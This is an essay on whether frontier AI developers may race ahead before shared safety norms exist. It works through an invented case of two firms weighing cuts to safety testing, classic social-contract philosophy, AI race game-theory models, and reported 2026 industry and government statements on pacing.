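# Is Competitive Conduct by AI Developers Justified Before Shared Safety Norms Exist?

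## The question and the situation in which it arises

A small number of companies and state projects build the most capable AI systems. These frontier developers compete for customers, staff and money, and governments increasingly treat leading in AI as a matter of national strength. Many of the people who run these projects and companies believe that the systems could do enormous harm if built carelessly. Safety work takes time, and a developer that does it may fall behind one that doesn't. The ethical question is whether a developer may act to get ahead while no agreed and reliable rule sets how much safety work must come first.

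### Alder and Birch

An invented case makes the question concrete. Alder and Birch are frontier developers. Alder has a trained model whose safety tests need four months. Birch will probably release a comparable model in two months, and it has said nothing about its tests. Alder can

The developer can finish the tests, release in two months with half of them done, or promise to finish them if Birch does the same under an outside check.

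Alder doesn't know whether the remaining tests would find nothing, a fault that takes a week to fix, or something that should keep the model off the market. It also doesn't know what Birch is doing. Birch's silence is consistent with carelessness or with more thorough testing than Alder's. No law forbids any of the three options.

Option (a) is unilateral restraint, which means holding back without a promise that rivals will do the same. Option (c) is a conditional commitment, which means publicly promising to hold back, or reserving permission to stop holding back, depending on what rivals do. As worded, (c) leaves open what Alder will do if Birch refuses. Alder might finish its tests anyway, or it might treat the refusal as permission to release early. These are very different promises, and the case for (c) depends largely on which one Alder means.

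Competitive conduct is action taken to gain or keep a lead over other developers. Releasing early to stay level with Birch is an example. Training faster, keeping results secret and opposing a rule can also be competitive conduct, depending on the developer's aim. The term doesn't imply that the conduct is right or wrong. Hiding a research result is competitive if the company wants to stop rivals from catching up, but not if it hides the result because criminals could use it.

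Conduct can be competitive even when its motive is good. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which it leads by example so that talent, customers and public pressure push rivals to adopt safer practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), concedes that this strategy works better when the company is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic's efforts to stay ahead are therefore competitive conduct, whether or not its reasons are good.

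### How a safety norm can be missing

A shared safety norm is a standard of caution that the main developers accept, expect one another to follow, and can be held to by others. It can be a law, but a professional custom is enough if people in the field can tell who follows it and breaking it has bad consequences for the offender.

Each part of that definition can be unmet while the others are met. Developers may disagree about what caution requires. Suppose Alder thinks a model of this kind needs four months of tests and Birch, in good faith, thinks six weeks is enough. If Birch releases after six weeks, it breaks no rule that it accepts. The companies disagree about the evidence and about how much risk is tolerable. More inspection wouldn't settle the disagreement, because neither company is hiding anything.

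A different problem arises if both companies think four months of testing is right but lack assurance, meaning good reason to believe that others will follow a rule if you do. Each suspects the other of planning to cut its tests short, and may cut its own short for that reason alone. Inspection would help a great deal in this case.

Assurance can also exist without enforcement. Alder and Birch might both have kept to four months for years, so that each has good reason to expect the other to continue, even though neither would face any particular penalty for stopping. Habit and reputation can sustain such an arrangement for a long time, but a change of management or a newcomer who never joined could end it. Amodei's case for legislation rests on a worry of this kind. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he argues that self-regulation falls short because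 a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

Whether an early release is justified depends on which of these situations the developer is in. If the developers honestly disagree about the risk, the one that releases early may be wrong without betraying anyone's trust. If it had no assurance that its rival would wait, it can say that it would have waited had it been able to trust the rival, and sometimes that is a serious reply. But if it knows that its rival is waiting, it is exploiting the rival's patience, and the lack of a penalty does not excuse it.

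### Where matters stood in December 2026

By then the heads of the leading American companies favored pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for the slowdown itself. According to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026), the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story, describes a second round on 30 November, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, within hours of one another, each called for common limits or human control.

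There is much less agreement on what a standard should contain. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, part of that second round, proposes thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and would make the first hurdle depend on whether people can still monitor the model. Amodei would leave the thresholds to a qualified agency and gives no figures, as Diario TI notes. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate". By contrast, Ya Libnan reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, sees Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, a set of rules that startups can't afford to follow but giants can. There is also a dispute about who should write the rules. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement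 on safety*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing them under an antitrust waiver.

The closest thing to a common text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. That is a little harsh, since each signatory is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. But the accord is voluntary, and as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, it establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

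The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's text, under which the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". A company with lax controls could pass if they worked as it intended. The findings go to the company's own board, so Birch could sign, hire an auditor and get a clean report without Alder learning how many months of testing Birch had done.

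On 3 December the signatories met administration officials and agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they are to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of December, and minimum internal standards for controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the January date. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards for auditing the controls. In early December the accord supplied only a timetable, but it could begin to supply assurance if those standards turn out to be common and public.

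California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Both laws are binding, but they leave developers considerable room to decide how much risk is acceptable, so neither sets a common rule for how much testing is enough. The US federal government has chosen voluntary measures. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a review of frontier models before release and let companies choose whether to participate. According to Axios in Ya Libnan, there were no new laws and "no real enforcement" between Amodei's September essay and the end of November.

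All three gaps were therefore open to some degree, but missing assurance best describes the situation. The accord's signatories could hardly object to a minimal rule that each company finish its own safety tests before release, since they have declared in writing that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. But they have no way to tell whether the others follow such a rule. OpenAI complains of this when it says that it makes major safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". For anything more ambitious, such as a shared ceiling on capability, developers would first have to resolve their disagreement over content, because no inspector can check compliance with a standard that nobody has written. Enforcement of such a standard is further off still. Every signatory is an American company, so even a strict version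 of the accord would not cover Chinese developers.

### Two contests that look alike

Business Standard's account of the September statements describes the difficulty as a coordination problem: slowing down may make sense if every major developer does it, but a company will find it hard to keep doing so if it believes a rival is still accelerating. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguish two quite different situations that fit this description.

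In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither race. Suppose the developers are Alder and Birch. If Birch rushes, Alder falls behind by waiting. If Birch finishes its tests, Alder can take the customers by getting to market first. Alder therefore rushes in either case. Birch reasons the same way, so both end up with half-tested models, though each would have preferred that both finish testing.

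In an assurance game, each side prefers to show restraint if the other does, and prefers to race if the other races. Writers also call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together and who each settle for a hare if they expect to be deserted. If Alder is in this position, it will want to finish its tests unless it expects Birch to rush, perhaps because it puts little value on a lead gained by releasing something unsafe.

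An assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma can look identical from outside. In either one, all the developers might be racing while sincerely saying they would rather nobody did, so the many public statements in favour of a general slowdown don't reveal which game they are in. The games differ in what Alder would do if it were certain that Birch was going to wait. In an assurance game, Alder would then do better to wait too, so good evidence that Birch will wait is enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, Alder would gain by racing ahead, and only a penalty or some other change in what each side stands to gain would hold it back. Option (c), with its outside check, therefore looks much more promising in an assurance game than in a prisoner's dilemma.

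### Four questions that people run together

People who ask whether Alder should race may have any of four things in mind.

One question is whether an early release would be prudent, meaning that it would serve Alder's own aims. It might keep customers, or it might end in an accident that ruins the company. Business Standard remarks that a company that slows down alone could lose ground. This is a point about prudence, and it does not by itself show whether an early release would be right or wrong.

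Permissibility concerns whether Alder would breach a duty to anyone, which is a separate question from whether its conduct would serve its own interests. A profitable release can wrong the people it endangers, and a company that wastes its lead through bad planning may have wronged no one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was speaking about permissibility when he wrote, in a post quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

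Excuse is also different from permission, and the easiest to confuse with it. Someone who breaks down a neighbour's door to save a child from a fire is justified, which means she did nothing wrong. A witness who lies in court because a gang has threatened her family has done something wrong, but most of us would blame her less. Pressure often works as an excuse rather than a justification. *Pacing the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone. If that is accurate, it may well soften the blame for those who give in, but it doesn't follow that they were right to do so.

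An excuse also helps very little in advance. Alder can't sensibly choose option (b) on the ground that people will later forgive it, because that would be admitting that the choice is wrong. Even with a good excuse, Alder would usually still have a duty to repair the damage and to get out of the position that produced the pressure. The excuse is also weaker if Alder helped create that pressure, for instance by lobbying against the rule that would have bound Birch.

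Finally, we can ask whether the contest itself is just. Alder might treat Birch fairly in a race that neither had any right to run, or cheat in a legitimate one. The justice of the contest is in doubt mainly because AI development creates risks for people who neither take part in the contest nor have agreed to it. Two companies can accept a risk for themselves, but not for everyone else.

This report tests Alder's three options against eight questions, in order. The first is what developers owe one another when there are no common rules. The second is what kind of contest Alder and Birch are in. The third is whether the ethics of market competition applies to that contest, and the fourth is whether the ethics of rivalry between states does. The fifth is whether Alder can defend an early release by saying that someone worse will build the model anyway. The last three are what Alder owes to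 outsiders, how hard it must work to make an agreement possible, and how much restraint it must show if Birch might not do the same.

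## What developers owe one another when there are no common rules

Philosophers usually approach this question through a state of nature, an imagined condition in which people live together without a government. Nobody there can enforce rules, so whatever people owe one another must have some other source. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought they owed one another less than other philosophers did, so a developer that wants to release early will find more support in his work than in that of most other writers.

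### What Hobbes permits

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes starts from the premise that people are roughly equal. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a trick or with help, so everyone has about the same hope of getting what they want. Two people who want a thing they can't share become enemies. Someone who only wants to keep what he has must still expect others to try to take it, and his most reasonable protection is "anticipation", or acting against them first. Modest people have to build up power too, because some of their neighbours enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their own safety requires.

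Hobbes calls this condition war even when nobody is fighting. Just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two, war is a known readiness to fight for as long as people have no assurance to the contrary. Alder's position looks a little like this. It might be content to test for four months and keep its current customers, but it can't tell whether Birch is content to do the same.

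Hobbes holds that each person in such a condition has the right of nature, which is the liberty to use his own power as he judges best to preserve his own life. Hobbes also derives a rule from reason that each person must seek peace as far as he has hope of obtaining it, and may use every advantage of war when he can't obtain it. He must be willing to give up his unlimited liberty if others give up theirs, but he needn't do so alone, because the others could then prey on him.

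Hobbes writes that nothing in the state of nature can be unjust, but he also holds that the laws of nature always bind *in foro interno*, in conscience, where they require a sincere wish that everyone follow them. They bind *in foro externo*, in outward action, only when a person has enough security that others will follow them too. Hobbes says that a person who has this security and still breaks them is seeking war.

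A developer can breach the inner duty even when its outward conduct is faultless. Suppose Alder offers to finish its tests if Birch does the same, but privately hopes that Birch will refuse, so that Alder can release early and blame Birch. A sincere company would make the same offer, but for Hobbes Alder has still breached the duty, because its purpose was against peace. He would also object to an offer that hid an exemption for the company making it, since nobody entering a peace may keep a right that he wouldn't let all the others keep.

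His account of agreements limits when a nervous developer can withdraw from one. In the state of nature, a pact in which each side trusts the other to perform later becomes void if either side reasonably suspects that the other won't. But the suspicion must come from something new. A fear that didn't stop a person from promising can't excuse him from performing. If Alder makes a pact with Birch knowing that Birch never publishes its test results, it can't later cite that as a reason to withdraw.

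### The Foole and the decisive lead

Hobbes has a character he calls the Foole raise the obvious objection. The Foole thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him, especially if he would gain so much that he no longer had to fear anyone else's power. A developer that expected a short lead to become permanent would be reasoning the same way.

Hobbes's reply covers agreements that some power will enforce and agreements in which the other side has already done its part. Suppose Birch has finished its tests because Alder promised to do the same, and Alder is now tempted to release without finishing its own. Hobbes gives two reasons for keeping the promise. First, a lucky result doesn't make an act wise if it could reasonably be expected to lead to ruin. Second, nobody survives danger alone, so everyone needs allies. A person who shows that he thinks it reasonable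 to cheat allies can find new ones only among people who misjudge him, and he can't sensibly count on their mistakes. Hobbes adds that seizing a throne by rebellion would teach others to try the same.

This argument has some force for developers, which need suppliers, investors, staff and sometimes a rival's warning about an attack. It has less force where a breach can stay hidden, and a company can hide an abandoned test fairly easily. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head*, a study of this chapter, calls the line between the Foole's views and Hobbes's own "very fine indeed". Both reason from their own advantage and differ mainly over how likely cheating is to backfire. Hobbes could tell a developer certain of a decisive lead only that its certainty is foolish. That is a good answer, but one that didn't depend on the odds would be better.

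### Whether a company can claim the permission

The right of nature protects a person's life. Hobbes explains that nobody can sign away the right to resist a killer, because every voluntary act aims at some good to the person who does it, and being killed brings that person none. A company isn't alive in this sense. Its owners can sensibly agree to sell it or close it, and they sometimes profit from doing so. If Alder fails, its investors lose money and its staff lose their jobs, which is bad but isn't an attempt on their lives.

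Hobbes's right includes the means of preserving life. That could be stretched to cover a salary, but market share is much further removed. He also has a separate law of nature against people who cling to things that are superfluous to them and necessary to others, and he holds them "guilty of the war" that follows. The customers Alder would gain by keeping level with Birch for two months are surely closer to superfluous than necessary. Bankruptcy, though not death, is a harder case than lost sales.

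Alder and Birch are also probably not in a state of nature at all. Hobbes's state of nature has no property, no industry and no courts. Alder and Birch own buildings, borrow from banks and sue people. If Birch broke into Alder's offices, the police would come. Hobbes says that where a power can compel people to keep their agreements, the fear of going first is no longer reasonable, so whoever agreed to go first must do it.

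A company that claimed the right of nature would have to grant it to everyone else. In the state of nature every person has a right to everything, so Birch could steal Alder's model, or frightened neighbours could wreck Alder's data center, without doing Alder an injustice. No developer wants this. Each would like the state to protect its property but leave it as free to release models as it would be in a state of war. Hobbes rules out this kind of private exemption.

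A more careful claim is that developers might be in a state of nature only on specific questions, such as how long to test an AI model. A government may have no rule on that question even if it is very good at preventing burglary.

This narrower claim has some merit. No court will make Birch wait if no law requires it to, and Alder can fairly decline to follow a testing rule that Birch ignores. But a gap in the rules about testing doesn't suspend the law of fraud or a company's ordinary responsibility for injuries its product causes. Developers in different countries have a better case, since no common government has authority over them. Hobbes himself compares kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at each other, though whether that comparison fits AI projects is a separate question.

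Even a developer with the full permission would have to seek peace first. Alder hasn't asked Birch anything, so it can't treat Birch's silence as a refusal. The heads of the leading American companies publicly favor pacing, so a developer in Alder's position could hardly say that asking was hopeless.

### The careful company that fails

The best reply on Alder's behalf is that human lives depend on its market share, even if a company's survival doesn't matter in itself. Suppose Alder really is more careful than Birch. If Alder waits and loses its customers, it also loses the money for safety research, the people who do it, and its influence with legislators. Birch will then build the later, more dangerous systems.

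This will sometimes be true, because a company with no product and no money has little influence. But the reply now rests on predictions instead of the right of nature, which a person may use without showing that anyone else will benefit. Alder is predicting that a two-month lag would make it lose its place in the field and not just have a bad quarter, that it would lose its influence too, that it would have used that influence well, and that all this outweighs the danger of a half-tested release. It needs evidence for each prediction. It also needs to have looked for safer ways to survive, such as raising money or selling an older model for longer.

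The reply justifies some competitive conduct much better than it justifies the release. It can support spending heavily on research, hiring away Birch's engineers or guarding a commercial secret. It is weakest as a reason to cut safety tests, because Alder's carefulness is the whole reason for wanting Alder to survive. A company might cut its tests only once and be careful afterward, but the same argument will be available next year, when there is another model and another rival about to release. Birch can use the argument too, since its silence doesn't suggest that it considers itself the careless one.

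### Duties that need no judge

John Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), also imagines people without a government, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He writes that they have liberty but are not in "a state of licence". Anyone who uses reason, he argues, can see that no one ought to harm another in life, health, liberty or possessions. His argument is partly religious, since he holds that God made human beings and they therefore have no right to destroy one another. He also takes an argument from the theologian Richard Hooker that doesn't depend on religion. Because people are equals, a person who expects others not to hurt him has no basis for claiming a special liberty to hurt them.

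Locke also distinguishes the state of nature from the state of war, which Hobbes treats as the same. People are in a state of nature when they have no common judge with authority over them. They are in a state of war when someone uses force without right, whether or not there is a judge. Without an AI regulator, then, Alder and Birch are at most in a state of nature. Birch may take Alder's customers by releasing first, but it uses no force against Alder, so Alder doesn't gain the liberties of someone under attack.

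Birch's release might endanger the public. If so, Alder could appeal to Locke's view that everyone in the state of nature has a right to restrain and punish those who break the law of nature, in proportion to the offence. Alder could invoke this right to warn people about Birch or to refuse to deal with it. But releasing a second half-tested model is not an exercise of this right, because it doesn't restrain Birch and it puts people who have done nothing wrong at further risk.

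Locke allows for self-preservation. He says each person ought to preserve the rest of mankind when "his own preservation comes not in competition". The most natural reading is that this limits the duty to help others, while the ban on taking or impairing their lives has its own, narrower exception for doing justice on an offender. A looser reading would apply the allowance to both, but the allowance would still concern a person's life, so it would help a failing company no more than Hobbes's right does.

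In this condition everyone judges his own case, and Locke admits that people do this badly. Self-love makes them lenient with themselves and their friends, while passion and revenge make them too hard on others. He adds that a man unjust enough to injure his brother will hardly condemn himself for it. Alder will be inclined to make both errors, finding its own half-finished tests reassuring and Birch's silence sinister without good evidence for either.

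So the duty not to harm holds before any authority exists, but Alder shouldn't put much trust in its own finding that it has met the duty. Hobbes agrees that nobody is fit to judge his own case. He also rules out anyone who stands to profit from one side's victory, because that person has taken a bribe, even if an unavoidable one. An auditor whom Alder pays and can dismiss would not meet that standard.

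### Which duties depend on what others do

Locke's law forbids harm, but it doesn't specify whether a model needs six weeks of testing or four months. In the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume offers a way to tell which duties need a common rule. He regards the state of nature as a "mere fiction", because people grow up in families and learn rules there. He argues that the rules of property and promising come from convention, a shared sense of interest that people express to one another and act on, each expecting the rest to do the same. In his example, two men rowing a boat keep time by convention, though neither has promised the other anything.

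Such conventions don't need a government behind them. In his discussion of political allegiance, Hume treats the rules of justice as binding on people before government exists. So Alder can't infer from the lack of a regulator that there is no convention. It has to look at what other developers do and what they have come to expect of one another.

A single act of keeping a duty of this kind may do no good. Someone who returns a fortune to a miser acts justly but leaves the public worse off. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume contrasts this with relieving a person in distress, which does good every time. In a later work, he compares benevolence to a wall, which rises with each stone added, and justice to a vault, whose stones would each fall without the others.

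A practical way to test any precaution is to ask what good it would do if Birch ignored it. If Alder alone observes a fixed waiting period after its tests have come back clean, the public gains very little, because a comparable model from Birch is already on sale. A ceiling on capability is similar, so Alder's reason to adopt either precaution depends heavily on whether others will. But telling customers truthfully which tests it has finished and warning them about a fault both do good even if Birch lies to everyone.

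Safety testing usually does good even if only one developer does it. If Alder finds and repairs a fault, that fault can't hurt the people who use Alder's model, whatever its rival Birch does. The benefit shrinks if Birch releases a model with the same weakness and criminals can use that one instead, but it will rarely disappear. Suppose that each half-tested model has a one percent chance of causing a serious accident, independently of the other. Releasing both makes the chance of at least one accident 1.99 percent, and it falls to one percent if Alder holds its model back. Alder's restraint therefore removes 0.99 percentage points of risk, compared with one full point if Birch's model were safe.

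Recklessness is only partly a matter of convention. Courts and engineers often judge care by what is customary in a trade, and AI developers have hardly any settled customs. In a country without speed limits, drivers may be unsure whether fifty is too fast on a given road, and an agreed limit would help everyone, but they still know not to drive past a school with their eyes shut. Alder knows that its remaining tests might reveal something that should keep the model off the market. Releasing the model without completing them is much more like driving with closed eyes than like choosing a disputed speed.

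Hume thinks natural concern for others is strongest towards family and weakest towards strangers, so humanity may seem a poor basis for duties to millions of unknown people. He answers that we correct for distance when we judge character, much as we don't think a face less beautiful because we see it from across a room. We approve of the same qualities in China as in England. If indifference to a stranger's misery counts against someone, being willing to risk causing it for the sake of sales should count against them more.

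### Promises between rivals

Locke holds that a bargain between a Swiss and a Native American in the woods of America binds them both, although they share no government, because truth and keeping faith belong to "men, as men". Hume disagrees in *Of the obligation of promises*, where he argues that a promise would be neither binding nor even intelligible before people had a convention of promising.

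The dispute makes no difference for Alder and Birch. They have no convention about testing, but they do have the very old convention of promising, which both companies use every day with customers, banks and employees. If Alder promises to finish its tests provided that Birch does, and Birch does, the promise binds Alder on either theory. Alder couldn't escape it by secretly intending to break it, since Hume thinks that a person who gives his word is bound by it even if he privately intends otherwise.

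Hume also describes what happens when people can't rely on promises. In his example, your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow. We would both gain if I helped you now and you helped me afterwards, but I don't expect you to return the favour, so I leave you to work alone. You do the same to me, and we both lose our harvests. His remedy is the promise, backed by the threat that nobody will ever again trust a person who breaks one. This works well among neighbours who farm side by side for decades, but less well if one farmer might reap a harvest so large that he no longer needs the others, which is what the Foole hoped for.

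### Being disposed to cooperate

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to close this gap in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which defends morality as a rational limit on the pursuit of one's own interest. The prisoner's dilemma shows why such a limit could benefit everyone. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, the main argument is that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally towards people who are similarly disposed, because this disposition brings the best results one can practically attain in dealing with them. Someone with this disposition is a constrained maximizer. She keeps agreements with other cooperators even when she would gain by cheating, and she doesn't let known cheats exploit her.

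Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose a developer gets 10 if both it and its rival finish their tests, 4 if both rush, 12 if it rushes while the rival waits, and 0 if it waits while the rival rushes. Half the developers will wait if they think their rival is willing to wait too, and the other half always rush. Let p be the chance that two willing developers recognize each other and both wait, and let q be the chance that a willing developer mistakes a rusher for a willing one and waits while the rusher rushes. In all other cases, both rush. The willing developers then average 4 + 3p − 2q, and the rushers average 4 + 4q.

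Willing developers do better than rushers when p, the chance that they recognize each other, is more than twice q, the chance that a rusher fools them. If p is 80 percent and q is 20 percent, the willing average 6 and the rushers 4.8. If the figures are 50 and 40 percent, the willing average 4.7 and the rushers 5.6. The developers have the same character and preferences in both cases, but in the second it is harder to tell which of them are willing.

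Because Birch is silent, Alder can't tell whether Birch would reciprocate, and Birch may not know whether Alder would. An outside check would raise p and lower q, so Gauthier's argument supports the conditional promise over both a silent wait and an early release. It also gives Alder a selfish reason to be open about its own tests, since cooperators can't find a company that hides its willingness to cooperate.

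A familiar objection is that the advantage of having a disposition may not be a reason to act on it, since Alder could still do better by releasing once Birch has waited. A company can address this problem more easily than a person can, because it can bind itself, for example by giving an outside body the contractual power to block a release. A statement of values is weaker, since the next chief executive can rewrite it. The more serious limitation is that an argument from mutual benefit, taken alone, justifies protecting only people who have something to offer. A villager who would suffer from Alder's mistake, but who can neither help nor hurt Alder, does not affect p or q. If Birch turns out to be a rusher, Alder may stop making sacrifices for Birch's sake, but it has learned nothing about what it may do to the villager.

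### Alder's four months

These arguments narrow Alder's choice. It may not lie about its tests or break a promise that Birch has relied on, even if no AI rule forbids either. It also may not release a model that it has good reason to think is seriously dangerous, because its duty to the people the model could injure doesn't depend on what Birch does.

If Birch turns down the conditional promise, Alder may therefore drop any restraint whose point depended on Birch joining in, such as an extra waiting period or a threshold stricter than is clearly needed for safety. Alder still has a duty of care, so it can't skip tests that protect people from its own model. Hobbes would add that Alder must have wanted Birch to accept, and Kant and John Rawls would go further and require Alder to help create just institutions.

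None of these writers can tell Alder how much of its testing the duty of care requires. Perhaps Alder spends three of the four months looking for faults that could injure people, and the last on an extra margin that it would like the whole industry to adopt. It would then owe the three months whatever Birch does, and could bargain over the fourth. The right division may be different, but Alder will be strongly tempted to conclude that it owes only two months, because Birch is due to release then. Someone with nothing to gain from the answer should therefore decide.

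## Working out what kind of contest it is

A developer that releases a half-tested model could nearly always have waited and lost some business. If it says it had no choice, it usually means that waiting would have left it worse off whatever its rival did. That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game waiting is worse only if the rival rushes, so the developer must also say what it expected its rival to do and on what evidence. The defence therefore depends on the structure of the contest, which writers on AI have been modelling for more than a decade.

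### Early race models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI, assuming it would be powerful enough to transform the world. A team can go faster by skimping on safety. The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. In that equilibrium, danger can rise with the number of teams and with the enmity between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

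The more a developer dislikes its rival, the more risk it has reason to accept in order to win. Suppose Alder values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, and Birch is certain to succeed safely if Alder doesn't get there first. If Alder values Birch's success at 0.8, it should accept at most a 20 percent chance of disaster in order to win. If it dislikes Birch and values its success at only 0.2, it should accept up to 80 percent, even though the technology is no more dangerous. Extra teams also matter, because each team is then more likely to have a close rival, so a small cut in safety is more likely to decide who wins.

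Surprisingly, the danger grows as the teams learn more about one another's progress. A team that knows a rival is one step behind also knows that a slightly shorter test will keep it ahead. If it had to guess where the rival was, the same cut would only slightly improve its chance of staying ahead, and it might decide the risk wasn't worth taking.

This doesn't necessarily count against openness between rivals, because knowing how fast Birch is moving is different from knowing how careful it is. Alder already knows that Birch will probably release in two months, which is the dangerous kind of information. What could reassure Alder is learning whether Birch will have finished its tests by then.

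Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, showed that a race need not be a dilemma. In their model, careless developers move s times as fast as careful ones but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize is close and large, the racers do better on average if everyone is careful, provided the chance of a setback exceeds 1 − 1/s. But careful behaviour spreads by imitation only if that chance exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

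With s = 1.5, these limits are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, carelessness spreads even though the racers would all gain from care. Above 78 percent, care spreads without outside pressure. Below 33 percent, the racers are better off if everyone is careless, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could then do harm. But they measure welfare by the racers' average payoff, which doesn't show whether carelessness would be good for anyone else.

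### The case that racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the argument that the United States should race China to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument assumes that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, understand what is at stake and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman grant these assumptions and argue that they make racing extremely dangerous.

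If superintelligence would let its owner dominate every other state, those states have reason to attack the project before it is finished. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it. Even if the state kept control, the system would give a few people there more power than courts and legislatures could check. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the contest is an assurance game, in which each state would rather hold back if it believed the other would too.

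They give mutual restraint a value of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. On the usual reading, restraint would be better whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma.)

One of their own examples shows that danger alone doesn't determine what kind of contest it is. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it regards loss of control and Chinese military dominance as equally bad, it will build, because 10 percent is less than 20. An agreement that cut the chance of China building to 5 percent would reverse the decision, even though the technology would be just as dangerous.

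The argument applies only partly to companies. Birch won't bomb Alder's data center, and if Birch succeeds, it won't govern Alder's staff. Alder therefore has less to fear from a race than a state does, but it also has much less to fear from losing. A company can't explain an early release by claiming that defeat would be as dangerous for it as for a state.

### Four versions of one table

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue in smaller steps, so it is easier to see which step matters. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every cognitive field. They argue from self-interest, mainly that of states. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind and revise them three times. They intend the numbers to show only how a player ranks the possible results.

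| Version | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Mutual racing | Restraint alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. A race is more dangerous | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Cooperation is worth more | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Version 1 is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival holds back, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing strictly dominates, meaning it is better whatever the rival does, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. If these were Alder's payoffs, it could truthfully say that waiting would have left it worse off whatever its rival did.

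Version 2 lowers the value of mutual racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several catastrophes that a race makes more likely, including war, misuse and loss of control, and observe that better engineering alone won't prevent most of them. A race also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next arrives.

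This makes the race more regrettable, but it gives neither side a reason to leave, because each still does better by racing whatever the other does. Many public warnings about AI have the same weakness, since a developer can fully agree that the race is terrible and keep racing.

In version 3, racing alone is worth only 3, because the winner may never get a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. Rivals could stay close behind, steal the leading model or sabotage the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer *strictly* dominant, but it is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if the rival races. Suppose Alder is 99 percent sure that Birch will hold back. Racing is then worth 2.98 and restraint 2.97. The two would be equal only if Alder were certain that Birch would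 hold back, so version 3 doesn't yet give Alder a reason to wait.

I think — or rather, the numbers suggest —

 that version 3 undersells their own case. If a lead is less likely to bring domination, being left behind should be less terrible too, yet its value stays at 0. At 1, Alder would have nothing to lose by holding back. Anything above 1 would make restraint the better answer to a racing rival.

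Version 4 raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation, perhaps helped by deterrence, would reduce the dangers and might make war less likely. Unlike the two earlier revisions, this change makes restraint the better response to restraint, which turns the contest into an assurance game.

But the extra value comes from things rivals do together, such as safety research and checking that everyone follows the rules, so two companies that each wait in silence get little of it. Alder and Birch might be in version 3 today and in version 4 only once they have an agreement, which is a reason to prefer the conditional promise to a silent wait.

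### How sure Alder has to be

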